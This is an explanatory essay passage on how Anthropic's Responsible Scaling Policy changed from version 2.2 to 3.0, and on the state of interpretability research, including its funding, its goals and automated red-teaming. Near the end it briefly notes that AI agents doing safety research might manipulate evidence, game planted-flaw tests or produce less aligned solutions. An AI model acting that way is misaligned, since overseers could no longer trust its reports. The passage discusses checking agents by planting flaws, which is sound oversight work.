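Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that general pledge. The table compares the versions.

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | Main exception | Role of interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
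| 1.0 (2023) | Whenever safeguards fell behind capabilities | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival close to causing a catastrophe | Probably necessary for ASL-4 |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Whenever safeguards were inadequate | A rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Possible evidence for an affirmative case |
| 3.0 (2026) | If it had a clear lead, or if all its close competitors had strong safeguards | Not needed, since there was no general pledge | One part of assessing a model's alignment |

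Anthropic mainly argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also thought that one developer might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone, and cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible." Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to satisfy, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

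Anthropic had also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Finally, the company thought Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

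The argument about competition in some ways supports a legal mandate. A law could bind every developer in its market, so rivals could not sell the kind of model that a complying company had held back. Williams and Freund similarly say that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic did so that June, when it proposed letting governments block dangerous models. But the ambiguity is a problem for a mandate. Even with full access to its own models, Anthropic could not tell whether they had crossed its own thresholds. A regulator with less access would find this harder, and developers could challenge its conclusion in court.

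The remaining commitments to delay depend heavily on other companies. If Anthropic has four close competitors, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of having strong safeguards, all four will have them only 41 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the promise to match careful rivals does not apply. The promise to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead lasts only as long as the company thinks it has one. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but that freedom gives it no additional reason to do so. The company has kept revising the details, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

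### Was it ever a promise?

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments in the revision, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had presented the old policy as an explicit commitment for which outsiders should hold the company accountable.

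Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and the exceptions meant that the promise was always conditional. They argue that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since this would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They would rather Anthropic were honest about what it would do than leave in place a promise it would not follow. But they accept that the pledge had made releasing a dangerous model more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and they worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding anything in return.

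That seems a reasonable judgement of the company, but it gives little reason for optimism about voluntary forcing. In the earlier model, a developer's incentive to do research depends on how likely it thinks enforcement is. If informed observers never expected a pause, the employees planning research budgets may not have expected one either. The pledge could still influence hiring, as Amodei and Painter say it did, but only as much as people inside the company believed it.

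Painter gave a bleaker explanation. He told TIME, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), that the change showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. On this view, the policy failed partly because of competition and partly because two and a half years of private forcing had not produced the science that the higher levels needed.

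Anthropic did keep its existing ASL-3 protections, much as the EPA set interim limits when it postponed the exhaust standards. The company also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. But the reports need outside review only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic will mostly be assessing itself.

### A goal without a score

The new policy replaced some of the old requirements with the roadmap's targets, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. One target in the roadmap's May 2026 edition was that by 1 October Anthropic would systematically assess its models' alignment, and that the assessments would "incorporate findings from our interpretability research" (Anthropic, 2026). The company would check its methods on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave, and publish the findings.

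On 19 October the company retired the goal. It had included interpretability in its assessments but had not tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models as extensively as planned. It did not set a new interpretability target and said it was still considering which goals would work best for alignment.

Anthropic did much better with another target in the same roadmap. It aimed to build a system by January 2027 that could find weaknesses in its safeguards better than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounties, which pay people for reporting faults. Anthropic compared the system with their entries on eight questions and three generations of classifiers, which made 24 combinations. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. It took one or two days each time, while the bounties took weeks or months. Anthropic declared the goal complete more than two months early.

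The red-teaming goal was probably easier, but it was also clear when it had been met, because engineers could check each week whether the system was beating the human entries. The goal to "incorporate" interpretability findings in a system card could be met with a single chart, and even a long report might not show that a model was safe. A target such as finding 80 per cent of the flaws that an independent team had planted would have been more useful, because even if Anthropic had missed it, outsiders would have learned by how much.

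### Money and people

Interpretability was already a substantial part of company safety research before these policies tightened or loosened. Delaney and colleagues' figure of 24 per cent comes to about 19 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, or roughly seven a year. Paper counts are a poor measure of spending, since one paper may take two people for a month and another 20 people for a year.

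Investors have since put money into specialist companies. Goodfire, the interpretability company that McGrath co-founded, raised $50 million in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors, and $150 million in February 2026. It hopes to sell tools for understanding and adjusting models, so investors evidently see some demand without a mandate. They may favour uses that customers will pay for, such as making a model more accurate, over proving that it isn't deceptive.

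Public funding has been smaller. The US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to Bau's project for studying large models. Britain's AI Security Institute began a fund for alignment research in 2025 with £15 million, only part of which was for interpretability. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an interpretability programme led by DARPA, the military research agency, but set no budget for it.

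The largest developers have far more money. Anthropic announced in 2026 that it had raised $65 billion in a single funding round. Hiring 300 more interpretability researchers at $1 million a year each would cost $300 million a year, or less than half a per cent of that sum. Computing power would add to the bill, but a company of this size could afford it. How much it spends depends on how valuable it thinks the research is compared with other uses of the money. A mandate could change that calculation for a rich developer, whereas a university laboratory mostly needs funding.

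Some researchers have meanwhile become less ambitious about what interpretability can achieve. Google DeepMind's team, which had already deprioritized sparse autoencoders, announced in December 2025 that it was moving away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would concentrate on specific safety problems, check its progress on measurable tasks, and use simple methods such as probes or prompting where they worked. No law or deadline forced this change. It suggests that at least one well-funded team thought the obstacle was the research strategy rather than the budget. The change would also be a problem for a mandate that required a full account of a model, though less so for one that required developers to detect planted flaws.

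### AI systems as researchers

AI could ease the shortage of skilled people. Models already label features and search for planted flaws, with mixed results. More general research agents have made faster progress. Anthropic reports on its *Alignment Science Blog* that agents it built outperformed human researchers on one open problem in alignment research. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and revised their methods.

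The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and progress on it is easy to score. If the weak model gets 60 per cent of answers right, and the strong model would get 80 per cent after training on correct answers, a method that reaches 75 per cent has closed three-quarters of the gap. Agents can therefore try hundreds of methods and keep the one that scores highest. Interpretability has no equally good score, and agents could learn to game planted-flaw tests just as developers could.

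The time saved also depends on how much of the work agents can do. If they could do 60 per cent of it ten times faster, and people did the rest at the usual speed, a ten-year project would take 4.6 years and a five-year one 2.3. Even if the agents did their part instantly, the ten-year project would take four years. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured what share of interpretability work agents can do. Anthropic thinks its systems might fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as early as 2027. If so, capabilities would probably advance faster too, and interpretability might gain little ground on the models it is meant to explain.

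People would also have to trust the agents' conclusions. Version 3.0 of the Anthropic policy warns that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be capable of manipulating the evidence. Anthropic has also found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. If agents report that a new model has no deceptive circuits, somebody has to check their work. A person could do this in part by planting flaws in a model and seeing whether the agents find them without being told what they are.

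### What more money could change

More money could soon buy computing power, engineers, and larger sets of altered models for testing detection methods. It could also draw in scientists from other fields, including neuroscientists, who Amodei thinks are especially well placed to contribute. These newcomers would need training, so doubling a budget would not double the number of experienced researchers in the first year. A mandate with a two-year deadline might mostly move experienced researchers from universities to the companies it covered. Grants could keep some of them in universities, though without access to frontier models.

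Money would help less with the lack of a measure of understanding. Funding 20 teams to look for a measure would improve the odds of finding one, but nobody can say by how much. Money also could not quickly supply examples of serious deception that arose by accident, which researchers could use to test their detection methods. Some studies also take a fixed amount of time, as Anthropic found with its biological trial, and may be out of date when they finish.

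Competition is a different kind of obstacle, because a company could triple its interpretability budget and still release a model it did not understand if a rival was about to release one. Anthropic's experience suggests that a promise to stop is hardest to keep when the missing safeguard depends on a scientific discovery and competitors are close behind. A law could hold all the competitors in its market to the same rule, but researchers would still have to make the discovery.
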